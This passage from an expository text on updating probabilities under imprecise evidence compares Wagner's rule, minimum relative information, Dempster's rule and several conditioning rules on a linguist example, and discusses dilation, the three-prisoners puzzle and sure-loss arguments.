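The listener has a prior over the four kinds of speaker and a mass function from the phrase. Wagner's rule and two other methods each combine these into a single posterior. One of the other two picks the posterior closest to the prior among those that respect the bounds. The other treats the prior as one more source and combines it with the mass function by Dempster's rule.

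The usual measure of closeness is *relative information*:

I(q, p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The relative information of q with respect to p is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise. The method of *minimum relative information* chooses the q with the lowest value among those that meet the constraints.

The listener's prior probability for Protestant northerners is 0.4, but the bounds allow at most 0.1. Among the posteriors that satisfy this limit, the one closest to the prior assigns them exactly 0.1 and multiplies the other three probabilities by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, since changing the proportions among those three would only add relative information. "Catholic" then has probability 0.75, which satisfies its lower bound of 0.7, so no posterior within the bounds is closer to the prior.

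To apply Dempster's rule, we multiply each prior probability by the plausibility of that outcome. The products are 0.16, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.03, and dividing each by their sum, 0.53, gives the posterior.

| | Prior | Wagner's rule | Minimum relative information | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
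| Protestant northerner | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Northerner (total) | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Relative information (natural log) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

All three posteriors respect the bounds, so the bounds cannot decide between them. But each implies something different about the phrases.

Minimum relative information leads to a posterior that implies speech habits the listener has no evidence for. It gives Protestant northerners 0.10. They could only have used the slang, which has probability 0.10, so the posterior implies that nobody else would have used it. The Protestant southerners' 0.15 must then come from the regionalism, which leaves only 0.05 of the regionalism's probability for Catholic southerners, although there are three times as many of them.

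Dempster's rule, like Wagner's, keeps the prior proportions within each focal set. The two differ only in that Dempster's rule also uses the population figures to change the probabilities of the phrases. In effect, it multiplies each mass m(E) by the prior probability p(E) and rescales. The products are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for "Catholic", 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "southerner" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for X, which rescale to 0.66, 0.15 and 0.19. Applying Wagner's rule to these new masses gives "northerner" a probability of 0.66 × 0.4 + 0.19 × 0.6, or 0.38.

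### Does the example refute minimum relative information?

Sherry May pointed out in 1976 that minimising relative information with the probabilities of a partition held fixed gives Jeffrey's rule. That made Jeffrey's rule look like a special case of a more general method. Wagner disagrees, because a listener who accepts both the bounds and conservation must give "northerner" a probability of 0.34, and the method gives 0.40. He concludes that its agreement with Jeffrey's rule is "simply a fluke". More fundamentally, he objects that the method revises probabilities without anyone having judged that the old conditional probabilities still hold, a practice Diaconis and Zabell called "mechanical updating".

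Defenders of the method reply that Wagner minimised over the wrong probabilities. On their view, the listener had a joint prior P over pairs of speaker and utterance before the stranger spoke. The evidence changes the probabilities of the utterances, and the minimisation should cover the pairs. Since the utterances form a partition, the result is Jeffrey's rule:

q(A) = Σ u(y) P(A|y)

This equals Wagner's posterior if P(A|y) = p(A|Γ(y)) for every phrase, that is, if each phrase is equally common in every group that could use it.

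The defenders add a fifth utterance, "anything else", that everyone can use, and choose the most even joint prior that fits the population figures and Γ. If the four phrases are a tiny part of what people say, this prior makes each phrase almost equally common in every group that can use it, and the probability of "northerner" is about 0.34. But with no information about how common "anything else" is, the prior has each group divide its speech equally among its options. Protestant northerners then use slang half the time, Catholic southerners use it a fifth of the time, and the probability of "northerner" is 0.39. So the reply recovers Wagner's answer only when the joint prior already satisfies conservation, at least approximately.

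The two sides disagree about what the listener starts with. Wagner's listener has a prior over speakers but none over pairs, so only the bounds constrain the minimisation. His critics think that anyone who considers the phrases has a definite joint prior, and that the constraint is u and Γ together. The counterexample fails if they are right, but if the listener has no joint prior, it succeeds against anyone who minimises using the bounds alone. A defender of minimisation could add conservation as a constraint, but then Wagner's posterior is the only candidate, which leaves nothing to minimise.

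### Inertial updating

*Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies people who have no joint prior. A patient, for example, might learn that 80% of similar patients improved with a treatment but have no idea how likely such a report was. In the paper's model, information is a set of probability functions, and the person adopts the member closest to their prior. People can differ in how they measure distance. The linguist's credal set is information of this kind.

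Relative information belongs to a large family of measures called *f-divergences*, which depend on the ratios q(x)/p(x). Dominiak and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, all of them give Jeffrey's rule when the information fixes the probability of a single event. Agreement with Jeffrey's rule is therefore no reason to prefer relative information to the others.

A different measure would not bring the listener closer to Wagner's answer either. Only the bound on Protestant northerners affects the result, and all f-divergences give the same result when the limit is on a single event, so "northerner" gets 0.40 under each of them. The sum of squared differences, which is not an f-divergence, also gives 0.40, though it adds 0.1 to the probability of each of the other three outcomes instead of scaling those probabilities.

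The measures can disagree about other kinds of information. Suppose the listener learns only that a Catholic southerner is at least three times as probable as a Catholic northerner. Minimising I(q, p) lowers the probability of "Catholic" from 0.5 to about 0.49, while minimising I(p, q), which is also an f-divergence, leaves it at 0.5. Two people with the same prior and information can therefore reach different posteriors if they minimise different measures.

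Under inertial updating, a person whose prior already fits the information does not change it. Wagner's rule may change it. In the earlier example, mass 0.4 on "Catholic" raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Dominiak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people received recommendations from an AI system without knowing how it produced them. People tended to keep their opinions when the recommendation agreed with them and to revise them when it did not. This is evidence of how people respond to such information, but it doesn't show how Wagner's listener should respond. The listener knows which posteriors are allowed and also knows, from u, the probability that the phrase was a Catholic one.

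They also show that if we treat information as a message and can assume anything about how messages arise, almost any way of revising probabilities counts as an application of Bayes's rule. In the linguist problem, a suitable joint prior could justify any probability for "northerner" from 0 to 0.8. The joint prior therefore needs support of its own, such as knowledge of how people in the country talk.

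### A limit on the posterior, or evidence to pool with a prior?

Dempster's rule kept the linguist's posterior within the bounds, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose only 1% of the population is Catholic, and the phrase was either a Catholic piety or slang that anyone might use, with probability 0.5 each. The masses are 0.5 on "Catholic" and 0.5 on X, so Bel(Catholic) = 0.5. "Catholic" has plausibility 1 and "not Catholic" has plausibility 0.5. Combining the masses with the prior gives "Catholic" a probability of

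0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

This is far below the supposed lower bound of 0.5. Wagner's rule gives 0.505, and minimum relative information gives 0.5.

The right answer depends on what the 0.5 means. If the listener has already taken into account how rare Catholics are and still considers piety and slang equally likely, the probability of "Catholic" is at least 0.5, and pooling would count the population figures twice.

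But the 0.5 may mean only that the sound fits both phrases equally well. If Catholics use the pious phrase as often as everyone uses the slang, Bayes's theorem gives 0.02, the same result as pooling. As with the sound engineer's scores, the bound fails because the 0.5 doesn't include the prior.

The large drop in the example shows that a result of Kyburg's, as Kłopotek (2018) restates it in *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data*, is not true in general. In this version, the interval from Dempster's rule always lies inside the interval from applying Jeffrey's rule to every member of the credal set. The prior in the example is exact, so Jeffrey's rule gives exactly 0.5, but Dempster's rule gives 0.02.

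Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, distinguish two interpretations of a belief function. In the first, it is a generalised probability, an opinion less precise than an ordinary probability function, and it makes sense to update it when new information arrives. In the second, it represents evidence, which we can think of as a function from a prior to a posterior. It makes sense to combine a belief function with something else by Dempster's rule only under this second interpretation. They attribute many of the theory's reported problems to confusion between the two.

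We can tell which interpretation a case requires by asking whether the masses should change if the prior did. Say the listener learns that the census was wrong and 30% of the population is Catholic. If that is a reason to raise the 0.5 for the piety, the 0.5 already includes the prior, and belief is a lower bound on the posterior. If the 0.5 should stay the same under any census, it is separate evidence that the listener still has to combine with the prior. Wagner's listener would have to reconsider u, but the sound engineer who knows nothing about the country would not.

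The test doesn't guarantee that Dempster's rule will combine separate evidence correctly. In the example with the engineer's scores, Bayes's theorem gives Protestant northerners 0.22, but Dempster's rule gives them 0.08 from the same prior and scores. Dempster's rule would be correct if every phrase were equally common in every group that could use it, but in that example Protestant northerners used only slang.

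Shafer points out that nothing in nature separates the prior from the new evidence. Even a Bayesian has to decide which evidence to base the prior on and which to condition on. On this view, the listener could judge the sound without considering the population, then pool that judgment with the population evidence. Shafer thinks belief functions are useful when no single body of statistics fits the question but several bear on different parts of it. For the linguist, these might be records of how often listeners mishear similar phrases and a census of the country. The argument supports pooling only if the listener can judge the sound without being influenced by the census.

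### Deriving Jeffrey's rule from Dempster's

In 1981 Shafer argued that Jeffrey's rule follows from Dempster's. If the new evidence bears only on the cells of a partition, every focal set is a cell or a union of cells, and combining the evidence with a prior leaves the proportions within each cell unchanged. This property, called rigidity, follows from what the evidence is about, so the person doesn't need to assume it separately.

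However, Dempster's rule produces the probabilities of the cells, whereas Jeffrey's rule takes them as inputs. In the example of the glimpsed coloured object, "green or blue" had a prior probability of 0.4. If we put mass 0.7 on "green or blue" and 0.3 on "red or yellow", Dempster's rule gives "green or blue" a probability of about 0.61, the same as Pearl's method. To get Jeffrey's 0.7, we have to start with masses of about 0.78 and 0.22, which represent the glimpse without the prior.

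The same approach reproduces Wagner's rule if we first divide each mass by the prior probability of its focal set and rescale the results to sum to 1. For the linguist, the divisions give 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and 0.1/1 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Combining these masses with the prior gives 0.30, 0.60, 0.04 and 0.06, which is Wagner's posterior.

Wagner finds this construction artificial because many other mass functions would work equally well. For example, we could put 0.25 on Catholic southerners, 0.45 on "Catholic", 0.25 on "Catholic or southerner" and 0.05 on X. This gives the same posterior, although none of the phrases singles out Catholic southerners. Wagner also objects that the construction hides the key judgement that the prior proportions still hold within each focal set.

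Shafer's derivation rests on a judgement of this kind, that the evidence bears only on the cells. But in practice the listener would have to work backwards from the desired posterior to find the masses. The derivation is more useful to someone who can assess the evidence separately from the prior. It also requires belief functions, so it has no counterpart to Wagner's extension to two-monotone bounds.

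### Rules that give new evidence priority

Dempster's rule treats its two inputs alike. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, argue that this suits two parallel sources but not a person who revises old beliefs in the light of new information. They propose conditioning the old belief function on each focal set of the new evidence and averaging the results:

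Bel(A) = Σ m₂(E) Bel₁(A|E)

Here m₂ is the new evidence, and Bel₁(A|E) is the old belief in A after Dempster conditioning on E. This is also one of Ichihashi and Tanaka's three rules.

The acquaintance who said that the stranger was Protestant, with support of 0.5, shows how much the order matters:

| Method | Belief in "Catholic" | Belief in "Protestant" |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.54 | 0.23 |
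| Averaging, with the phrase as new evidence | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Averaging, with the testimony as new evidence | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With the phrase as new evidence, "Catholic" keeps its full 0.70, because the rule rescales separately within each focal set of the new evidence. A conflict between the testimony and the Catholic phrases therefore does not make those phrases less probable. Dempster's rule rescales everything at once, so the same conflict lowers their probability.

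Dubois and Prade see a further advantage when the old beliefs rule out part of the new evidence. If the acquaintance were infallible, the Catholic phrases would be impossible. Dubois and Prade's rule would then give no answer, while Dempster's rule would discard those phrases and leave the listener certain that the stranger is Protestant. But the listener needs a reason to treat one source as new, and the order in which the two arrived is a weak reason for choosing between 0.70 and 0.35.

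Another of Ichihashi and Tanaka's rules conditions by counting only the old masses that lie wholly inside E. It cannot use the acquaintance's testimony as the old belief, because that testimony gives "Catholic" a belief of 0 and the rule would have to divide by that 0.

Smets (2013), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, gives new evidence even more priority. He requires the revised belief to equal the new evidence wherever the new evidence is defined. He rejects the rules of Shafer, of Dubois and Prade, and of Ichihashi and Tanaka because they violate this requirement. If the evidence concerns only religion, old beliefs can still determine how belief divides between north and south. But the linguist's evidence concerns both "Catholic" and "southerner", which together distinguish all four kinds of speaker, so the listener must adopt Bel unchanged and discard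 the population figures. Smets writes that his rules cover Wagner's solution, but they do so only when the focal sets don't overlap. In the linguist example, Wagner's posterior for "Catholic" is 0.9, whereas Smets's requirement gives 0.7.

Zhou, Wang and Qin, in *Belief-Kinematics Jeffrey's Rules in the Theory of Evidence*, keep Smets's requirement and try to add a justifying condition like conservation, which Wagner found missing from Ichihashi and Tanaka's rules. In one version, they require old masses that involve exactly the same cells to keep their proportions to each other. They prove that only one revised belief function satisfies both this condition and Smets's requirement, and that it is also the closest to the old one by a suitable measure.

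An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how odd their condition can be. A piece of cloth is green, blue or violet, and may or may not sell tomorrow. The old belief that it will sell is 0.35. This includes a mass of 0.05 on the set "green and sold, or violet and sold", the only old focal set that involves exactly green and violet. Someone then inspects the cloth by candlelight, and the mass on "green or violet" rises to 0.20. Under the condition, all of this mass goes to "green and sold, or violet and sold". Belief in a sale therefore rises to 0.44, despite a small fall in the masses on single colours. It is hard to see why light too poor to distinguish green from violet should make a sale more credible, so a person would seldom have grounds to accept the condition.

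*A Study of Jeffrey's Rule With Imprecise Probability Models* (Miranda and Van Camp, 2023) uses conditions that are easier to judge. The revised lower probabilities must be at least as strong as every judgement in the new evidence about the cells and every old judgement conditional on a cell. The rule takes the weakest set of judgements that satisfies both conditions. For example, if the glimpse justified only a probability of at least 0.6 for "green or blue", and the prior probability of green given "green or blue" was 0.5, the lower probability of green would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

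This rule needs a partition, so the listener would have to apply it to the phrases. If the listener knows only which speakers could have used each phrase, the rule gives back the original bounds. To use the population figures, the listener still needs a judgement about how people talk, such as conservation.

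## Learning that an event is true: rival rules of conditioning

A listener who has settled on a single posterior can condition it in the ordinary way after learning which region the stranger comes from. Wagner's posterior gives "Catholic" a probability of 0.90, which rises to 0.91 if the stranger is a southerner and falls to 0.88 if a northerner.

A listener without the population figures has only the bounds from the phrase, which put the probability of "Catholic" between 0.7 and 1. There are several ways to condition such bounds on an event E, and Suppes and Zanotti pointed out that no single one corresponds to ordinary conditional probability.

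### Three rules

*Generalized Bayes conditioning* conditions every member of the credal set on E and takes the lowest and highest results:

lowest q(A|E) = Bel(A∩E) / [Bel(A∩E) + 1 − Bel(A∪not-E)]

highest q(A|E) = Pl(A∩E) / [Pl(A∩E) + Bel(not-A∩E)]

The first formula comes from writing q(A|E) as q(A∩E) / [q(A∩E) + q(not-A∩E)]. This fraction is lowest when q(A∩E) takes its smallest possible value, Bel(A∩E), and q(not-A∩E) takes its largest, Pl(not-A∩E), which equals 1 − Bel(A∪not-E).

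One member q of the credal set reaches both limits at once. If a focal set contains an outcome in not-A∩E, q assigns the set's whole mass to such an outcome. If it contains none there but has an outcome outside E, q assigns the mass to that outcome instead. The remaining focal sets lie inside A∩E, so q(A∩E) equals Bel(A∩E). Swapping A and not-A gives the second formula.

Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, list four other works that contain these formulas, including Dempster's 1967 paper, and none of the four credits another for them. Fagin and Halpern's main result is that the new lower bounds again form a belief function. They require Bel(E) to be positive, but Wagner notes that Bel(not-E) need only be less than 1, provided we leave out the members of the credal set that give E probability 0. The linguist example needs this extension because "northerner" has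 belief 0.

*Dempster conditioning* combines the mass function with a second source that has all its mass on E. Each focal set F shrinks to F∩E. Sets with no outcome in E drop out, and we divide the masses of the others by their total, which is Pl(E). Since F∩E overlaps A exactly when F overlaps A∩E, the new plausibility of A is

Pl(A∩E) / Pl(E)

The new belief in A counts the focal sets that lie inside A∪not-E, minus those that dropped out:

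[Bel(A∪not-E) − Bel(not-E)] / [1 − Bel(not-E)]

Suppes and Zanotti proposed *geometric conditioning* as an alternative. It keeps only the focal sets that lie inside E. The new belief in A is Bel(A∩E) / Bel(E), and its new plausibility is 1 minus the new belief in not-A. In effect, this rule conditions on the evidence having implied E, which is a stronger condition than E being true.

All three rules agree when Bel(E) and Bel(not-E) add up to 1, as they always do for an ordinary probability.

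### Learning the stranger's region

If we learn that the stranger is a southerner, Dempster conditioning moves the 0.7 from "Catholic" to "Catholic southerner". The regionalism and the slang are compatible with both Catholic and non-Catholic southerners, so the other 0.3 goes to "southerner". The interval for "Catholic" stays at [0.7, 1].

If the stranger is a northerner, the phrase cannot have been the regionalism. That leaves 0.7 on "Catholic northerner" and 0.1 on "northerner". Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.875 and 0.125, so the interval for "Catholic" becomes [0.875, 1].

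Under generalized Bayes conditioning, "Catholic" can have any probability from 0 to 1, whether the person is a southerner or a northerner. For a southerner, Bel(Catholic southerner) = 0 and Pl(Protestant southerner) = 0.3, so the lowest value is 0/(0 + 0.3) = 0. The highest is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. For a northerner, the lowest value is 0/(0 + 0.1) = 0 and the highest is 0.8/(0.8 + 0) = 1.

| Rule | Before | Stranger is a southerner | Stranger is a northerner |
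|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | [0.7, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Dempster | [0.7, 1] | [0.7, 1] | [0.875, 1] |
| Geometric | [0.7, 1] | [0, 1] | Undefined |

Two members of the credal set are enough to produce all four generalized Bayes extremes:

| | Catholics all northern | Catholics all southern |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.8 | 0 |
| Catholic southerner | 0 | 0.9 |
| Protestant northerner | 0 | 0.1 |
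| Protestant southerner | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of "Catholic" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Given "southerner" | 0 | 1 |
| Given "northerner" | 1 | 0 |

The first gives the Catholic phrases and the slang to Catholic northerners and the regionalism to Protestant southerners. The second gives the slang to Protestant northerners and everything else to Catholic southerners.

Dempster conditioning excludes some of these possibilities. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, show that Dempster's rule conditions only the members of the credal set that give E its highest probability. For "southerner" that probability is 1, so the entire 0.7 from the Catholic phrases must go to Catholic southerners. For "northerner" it is 0.8, and at least 0.7 of that must go to Catholic northerners. Geometric conditioning uses only the members that give E its lowest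 probability. For "southerner" that probability is 0.2, all of it from the regionalism, which is not evidence about religion.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler call Dempster conditioning a "maximum likelihood update", because it keeps only the opinions under which E was most probable. Augustin and Schollmeyer suspect that Dempster conditioning overfits, and discuss a compromise that Cattaneo introduced in 2014. This compromise keeps every opinion that gives E at least α times the highest probability that any opinion in the set gives it. The rule is generalized Bayes conditioning when α is 0 and Dempster conditioning when α is 1.

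With α = 1/2, the listener keeps the members that give "southerner" a probability of at least 0.5. Protestant southerners can account for at most 0.3 of this probability, so Catholic southerners must account for at least 0.2, and the lower bound for "Catholic" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. But the evidence from the phrase gives no basis for choosing α.

### Dilation

Under generalized Bayes conditioning, the listener knows less about the stranger's religion after learning the region, whichever region it is. This is an example of *dilation*, in which every possible answer to a question widens the interval for some proposition.

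*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives an example from a clinical trial in which two patients, Oreta and Tang, are randomly assigned different treatments. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more is 1/2. Once we learn who got which treatment, but still know nothing about the treatments or the patients, the interval for this probability becomes [0, 1]. The 1/2 depended on the random assignment, and the symmetry ends when we know the result. Similarly, the listener's 0.7 applies to a stranger whose region is unknown, and the phrase evidence does not show how religion varies between regions.

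No single probability function behaves this way. The probability of "Catholic" is a weighted average of its probabilities given "southerner" and given "northerner", so they cannot both be below it. Any member of the credal set that gives "Catholic" probability 0 for a southerner must give it at least 0.875 for a northerner, but the two [0, 1] intervals do not show this connection.

According to Gong and Meng, whether dilation is a defect depends on what the intervals are for. If they estimate an unknown quantity, it is troubling that new information is certain to make them less precise. If they are betting prices, a wider interval only means that the person declines more bets.

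Declining bets can still be costly. Before learning the region, the listener would gladly pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the stranger is Catholic. After learning it, the listener would pay nothing for the ticket, whatever the region. The listener can foresee this, and so has a reason to avoid free information until after buying the ticket. A person with a single probability function never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

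Dilation also conflicts with a principle of belief revision. The AGM axioms, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, require a person who learns something consistent with their beliefs to keep those beliefs and add the new information. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-Like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) shows that conditioning an imprecise model can violate this requirement.

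Their counterexample is equivalent to a case in which a person judges only that "b or d" is at least as probable as "a or c", and then learns that the truth is a or b. The probability of b can now be anything from 0 to 1, so the person can no longer say that b is at least as probable as a. If the person learns "c or d" instead, they likewise can't say that d is at least as probable as c. Dempster conditioning would preserve the judgement in both cases. It starts with mass 0.5 on {b, d} and 0.5 on the whole set, and after the person learns "a or b" it gives b the interval [0.5, 1].

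But Dempster conditioning can cause dilation too. Gong and Meng imagine a poll before the 2016 US election that asks people whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump and whether they are Democrats or Republicans. Forty per cent answer both questions, 20% give only their vote, 20% give only their party and 20% answer neither. The answers are evenly divided within each group. Clinton's share of the vote is then between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a respondent's party changes the interval as follows, and the numbers are the same for both parties:

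| Rule | Probability of a vote for Clinton |
|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Dempster | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Geometric | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Gong and Meng prove that whenever learning the answer to a yes-or-no question dilates an interval under Dempster conditioning, it narrows the interval under geometric conditioning, and vice versa. It is also puzzling for an interval to narrow regardless of the answer, because if every answer rules out the same values, it is hard to see why the person did not rule them out before asking.

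### The three prisoners and sure loss

In the three-prisoners puzzle, prisoners a, b and c each start with a 1/3 chance of living. The jailer names either b or c as a prisoner who will die, and he can choose between them only if a will live. Suppose he names b.

This means that either a or c will live. The case in which c lives and the jailer says "b" has probability exactly 1/3. The case in which a lives and the jailer says "b" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3, because the jailer might have said "c" instead. Generalized Bayes conditioning therefore puts the probability that a lives between 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0 and (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

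Dempster conditioning keeps the full 1/3 for each of the two possibilities, that a lives and that c lives, so a's chance of living becomes 1/2. Geometric conditioning keeps only the case in which c lives, because only then was the jailer certain to say "b", so a's chance becomes 0.

These answers correspond to different assumptions about the jailer. If he says "b" with probability α when a will live, then a's chance after hearing "b" is α/(1 + α). This is 1/2 when α = 1, 1/3 when α = 1/2 and 0 when α = 0. Fagin and Halpern explain that Dempster conditioning gives the correct result for a changed process in which the outcome makes E true whenever the starting information leaves a choice. They consider this a somewhat unnatural way to update.

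By symmetry, Dempster conditioning also puts a's chance of living at 1/2 if the jailer says "c", although no single habit of the jailer's could justify both results. Because the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says, anyone who bets by this rule is exposed to a sure loss. Before the jailer speaks, an onlooker sells for 1/3 a ticket that pays 1 if a lives. Afterwards the onlooker is willing to buy it back for 1/2, and so loses 1/6 either way. Under geometric conditioning, the onlooker would buy the ticket for 1/3 and then be willing to give it away.

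Generalized Bayes conditioning cannot lead to a sure loss of this kind. Some member of the credal set gives A its lowest probability, Bel(A). That value is an average of the member's conditional probabilities for A given each possible answer, so at least one of these is no higher than Bel(A). The lower bound therefore cannot rise after every answer, and by a similar argument the upper bound cannot fall after every answer.

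According to Gong and Meng, this is why Walley and the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray regarded generalized Bayes conditioning as the only coherent rule. Wheeler notes in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that Walley's theory avoids all the anomalies Gong and Meng discuss except dilation. Dilation occurs in the prisoners' case, where a's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2] after either answer.

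Even so, the interval can be precise enough for a decision. After the jailer says "b", prisoner a should accept an offer to swap fates with c. The swap cannot make a worse off, because a's chance is at most 1/2 and c's is at least 1/2.

If A starts with the interval [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance, neither generalized Bayes nor geometric conditioning can narrow it by conditioning on any event with positive belief, but Dempster conditioning sometimes can. None of the three rules both avoids sure loss and lets a person learn from complete ignorance.

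### Dempster's interval lies inside the other

In every example so far, Dempster's interval lies inside the generalized Bayes interval. This is true in general:

lowest q(A|E) ≤ Dempster belief ≤ Dempster plausibility ≤ highest q(A|E)

Some member q of the credal set has q(A∩E) = Pl(A∩E). Since q(E) is at most Pl(E), q(A|E) is at least Pl(A∩E)/Pl(E), which is Dempster's plausibility. The upper end of the generalized Bayes interval is therefore at least that high. The same argument applied to not-A gives the lower end. Gong and Meng show that geometric intervals also lie inside the generalized Bayes interval.

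In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, Kyburg uses the theorem to ask whether the narrower interval is an advantage. The narrower interval affects a decision only if it singles out one option where the wider interval leaves several open. In Kyburg's example, an urn holds black and white iron balls, some of them magnetic, and sampling has established only bounds on the proportions. Given that a ball is white, Dempster conditioning gives a probability of exactly 0.8 that it is magnetic. Kyburg states the generalized Bayes interval as 0.5 to 0.8, but the lower end calculated from the masses in the example is about 0.67.

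Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the white ball is magnetic costs 75 cents. Someone who accepts Dempster's answer has to buy it, while someone who accepts the wider interval may buy or refuse. All the sampling data are consistent with a probability below 0.75, at which the ticket loses money on average. Kyburg suggests that any further reason to buy may belong in a rule for making decisions, not in a rule for interpreting evidence.

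Kyburg also gives an example in which the sharper answer is appealing. In some area, 70% of soft berries and 60% of red berries are good to eat. Dempster's rule gives a soft red berry a probability of 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, of being good, while the percentages alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. The sharper answer is correct if half of all berries are good, and if softness and redness are independent both among good berries and among bad ones. Someone with reason to believe these assumptions can add them to the model. Kyburg concludes that the benefits of the narrower intervals are "limited and questionable".

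The theorem covers only evidence that makes E certain. Kyburg extended it to uncertain evidence, but the earlier example in which 1% of the population was Catholic shows that the extension can fail.

Generalized Bayes conditioning has its own practical drawback. Fagin and Halpern show that if we condition on one event, keep only the resulting bounds and then condition on another, the order can matter. The bounds can omit information about the credal set, such as the fact that two outcomes are equally probable in every member. Conditioning each member in two steps would avoid the problem but requires keeping track of the whole set. Dempster conditioning gives the same result in either order.

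### Revising the evidence or asking about a population

Dubois and Prade distinguish two tasks called conditioning. In *focusing*, a person applies unchanged general knowledge to a particular case, such as using a survey of all voters to draw conclusions about a Democrat. In *revision*, a person changes the knowledge or evidence because of something new. Augustin and Schollmeyer associate generalized Bayes conditioning with focusing, and both Dempster and geometric conditioning with revision.

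The poll shows why focusing requires the wider interval. Suppose we want to know what share of Democrats will vote for Clinton. Ten per cent of the respondents are known to be Democrats who will vote for Clinton. Up to 50% could be Democrats who will vote for Trump, depending on the answers that other respondents left out. The share could therefore be as low as 10/60, or 17%. Dempster's lower limit of 29% would exclude shares that are consistent with the data.

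Dempster's answer is right in one version of Smets's army camp example. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard a post, and the soldiers know in advance that they cannot reach post 2. The first soldier, who would otherwise choose between posts 1 and 2, has to go to post 1, where the third soldier always goes. The belief that the guard is at post 1 is therefore 2/3. A probabilist can agree, because closing post 2 does not affect which soldier the officer picks.

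In the earlier version, where post 2 was open and the attacker merely saw that it was empty, Dempster conditioning gives the same interval for post 1, [2/3, 1]. Generalized Bayes conditioning gives [1/2, 1], because the empty post may be evidence that the officer did not pick the first soldier.

Gong and Meng draw a similar distinction in an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer and a wrestler are about to fight, and we know nothing about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster conditioning gives the boxer a 1/2 probability of having won. Generalized Bayes conditioning leaves the boxer's interval at [0, 1] and widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1].

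If the witness only saw both events and noticed that they matched, Gong and Meng favour the generalized Bayes answer, since we don't know how the two events are related. But if the witness means that the coin somehow decides the fight, the boxer's chance should be the same as the coin's. Dempster conditioning then gives the right answer, because the witness's report adds a fact about how the world works.

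To tell such cases apart, we need to know what else the person might have learned. Shafer has argued since 1985 that conditioning on an event is legitimate only under a *protocol*, which specifies in advance what a person may learn at each stage. In *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, Shafer (2021) adds that few events can represent everything the person knows at some stage. With three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order, only 15 of the 256 events can. People often cannot supply a protocol for real evidence, so Shafer thinks they also need methods, such as Dempster's rule, for combining evidence they did not anticipate.

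This defence gives up the idea that Dempster conditioning updates bounds on a probability, as Smets accepts. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, he calls generalized Bayes conditioning the obvious choice for a set of probability functions and says that Dempster conditioning has no justification there. He concludes that critics who compare the two rules in that setting are not addressing the view they mean to criticise. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote Shafer's similar warning from 1990 that inventing lower bounds on true probabilities and combining them by Dempster's rule is likely to give misleading results.

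Wagner's listener wants bounds on a posterior, so Dempster conditioning is risky in the linguist problem. Dempster conditioning keeps the probabilities of the phrases at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 after the listener learns that the stranger is a southerner. But only southerners use the regionalism, so learning this should make the regionalism more probable unless the listener was already certain that the stranger was a southerner.

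The listener can avoid choosing between the rules by judging the phrases again with the region in mind. If the Catholic phrases still seem to have probability 0.7, that is a sound lower bound for "Catholic". If they now seem to have only 0.5, the bound is 0.5. To make this judgment, the listener needs to know something about how southerners talk, which the original u and Γ do not contain.

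## Bounds on an unknown parameter in statistics

Wagner's listener took the prior from population statistics. Suppose instead that there is no census, and the listener asks ten randomly chosen inhabitants about their religion. Seven are Catholic and three are Protestant. What can the listener conclude about θ, the share of Catholics in the country?

Statisticians call an unknown quantity like θ a *parameter*. Bayes's theorem requires a prior for θ, which the listener may not have. Dempster devised his bounds for such problems. In *New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data* (1966), he derived lower and upper posterior probabilities for a success rate, a year before he published the general construction.

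### One respondent

In an imaginary list of all the inhabitants, with the Catholics first, U is the respondent's position on a scale from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. The respondent is Catholic exactly when U ≤ θ. The respondent is chosen at random, so U has a uniform distribution. The listener learns the respondent's religion but not U.

The possible values of U form the related set, and the possible values of θ form the outcome set. If the respondent is Catholic, U is compatible with every θ in the interval [U, 1]. There are now infinitely many focal sets, but the definitions of belief and plausibility still apply. The whole interval lies above x when U > x, and some of it always does, so for any x below 1

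Bel(θ > x) = 1 − x

Pl(θ > x) = 1

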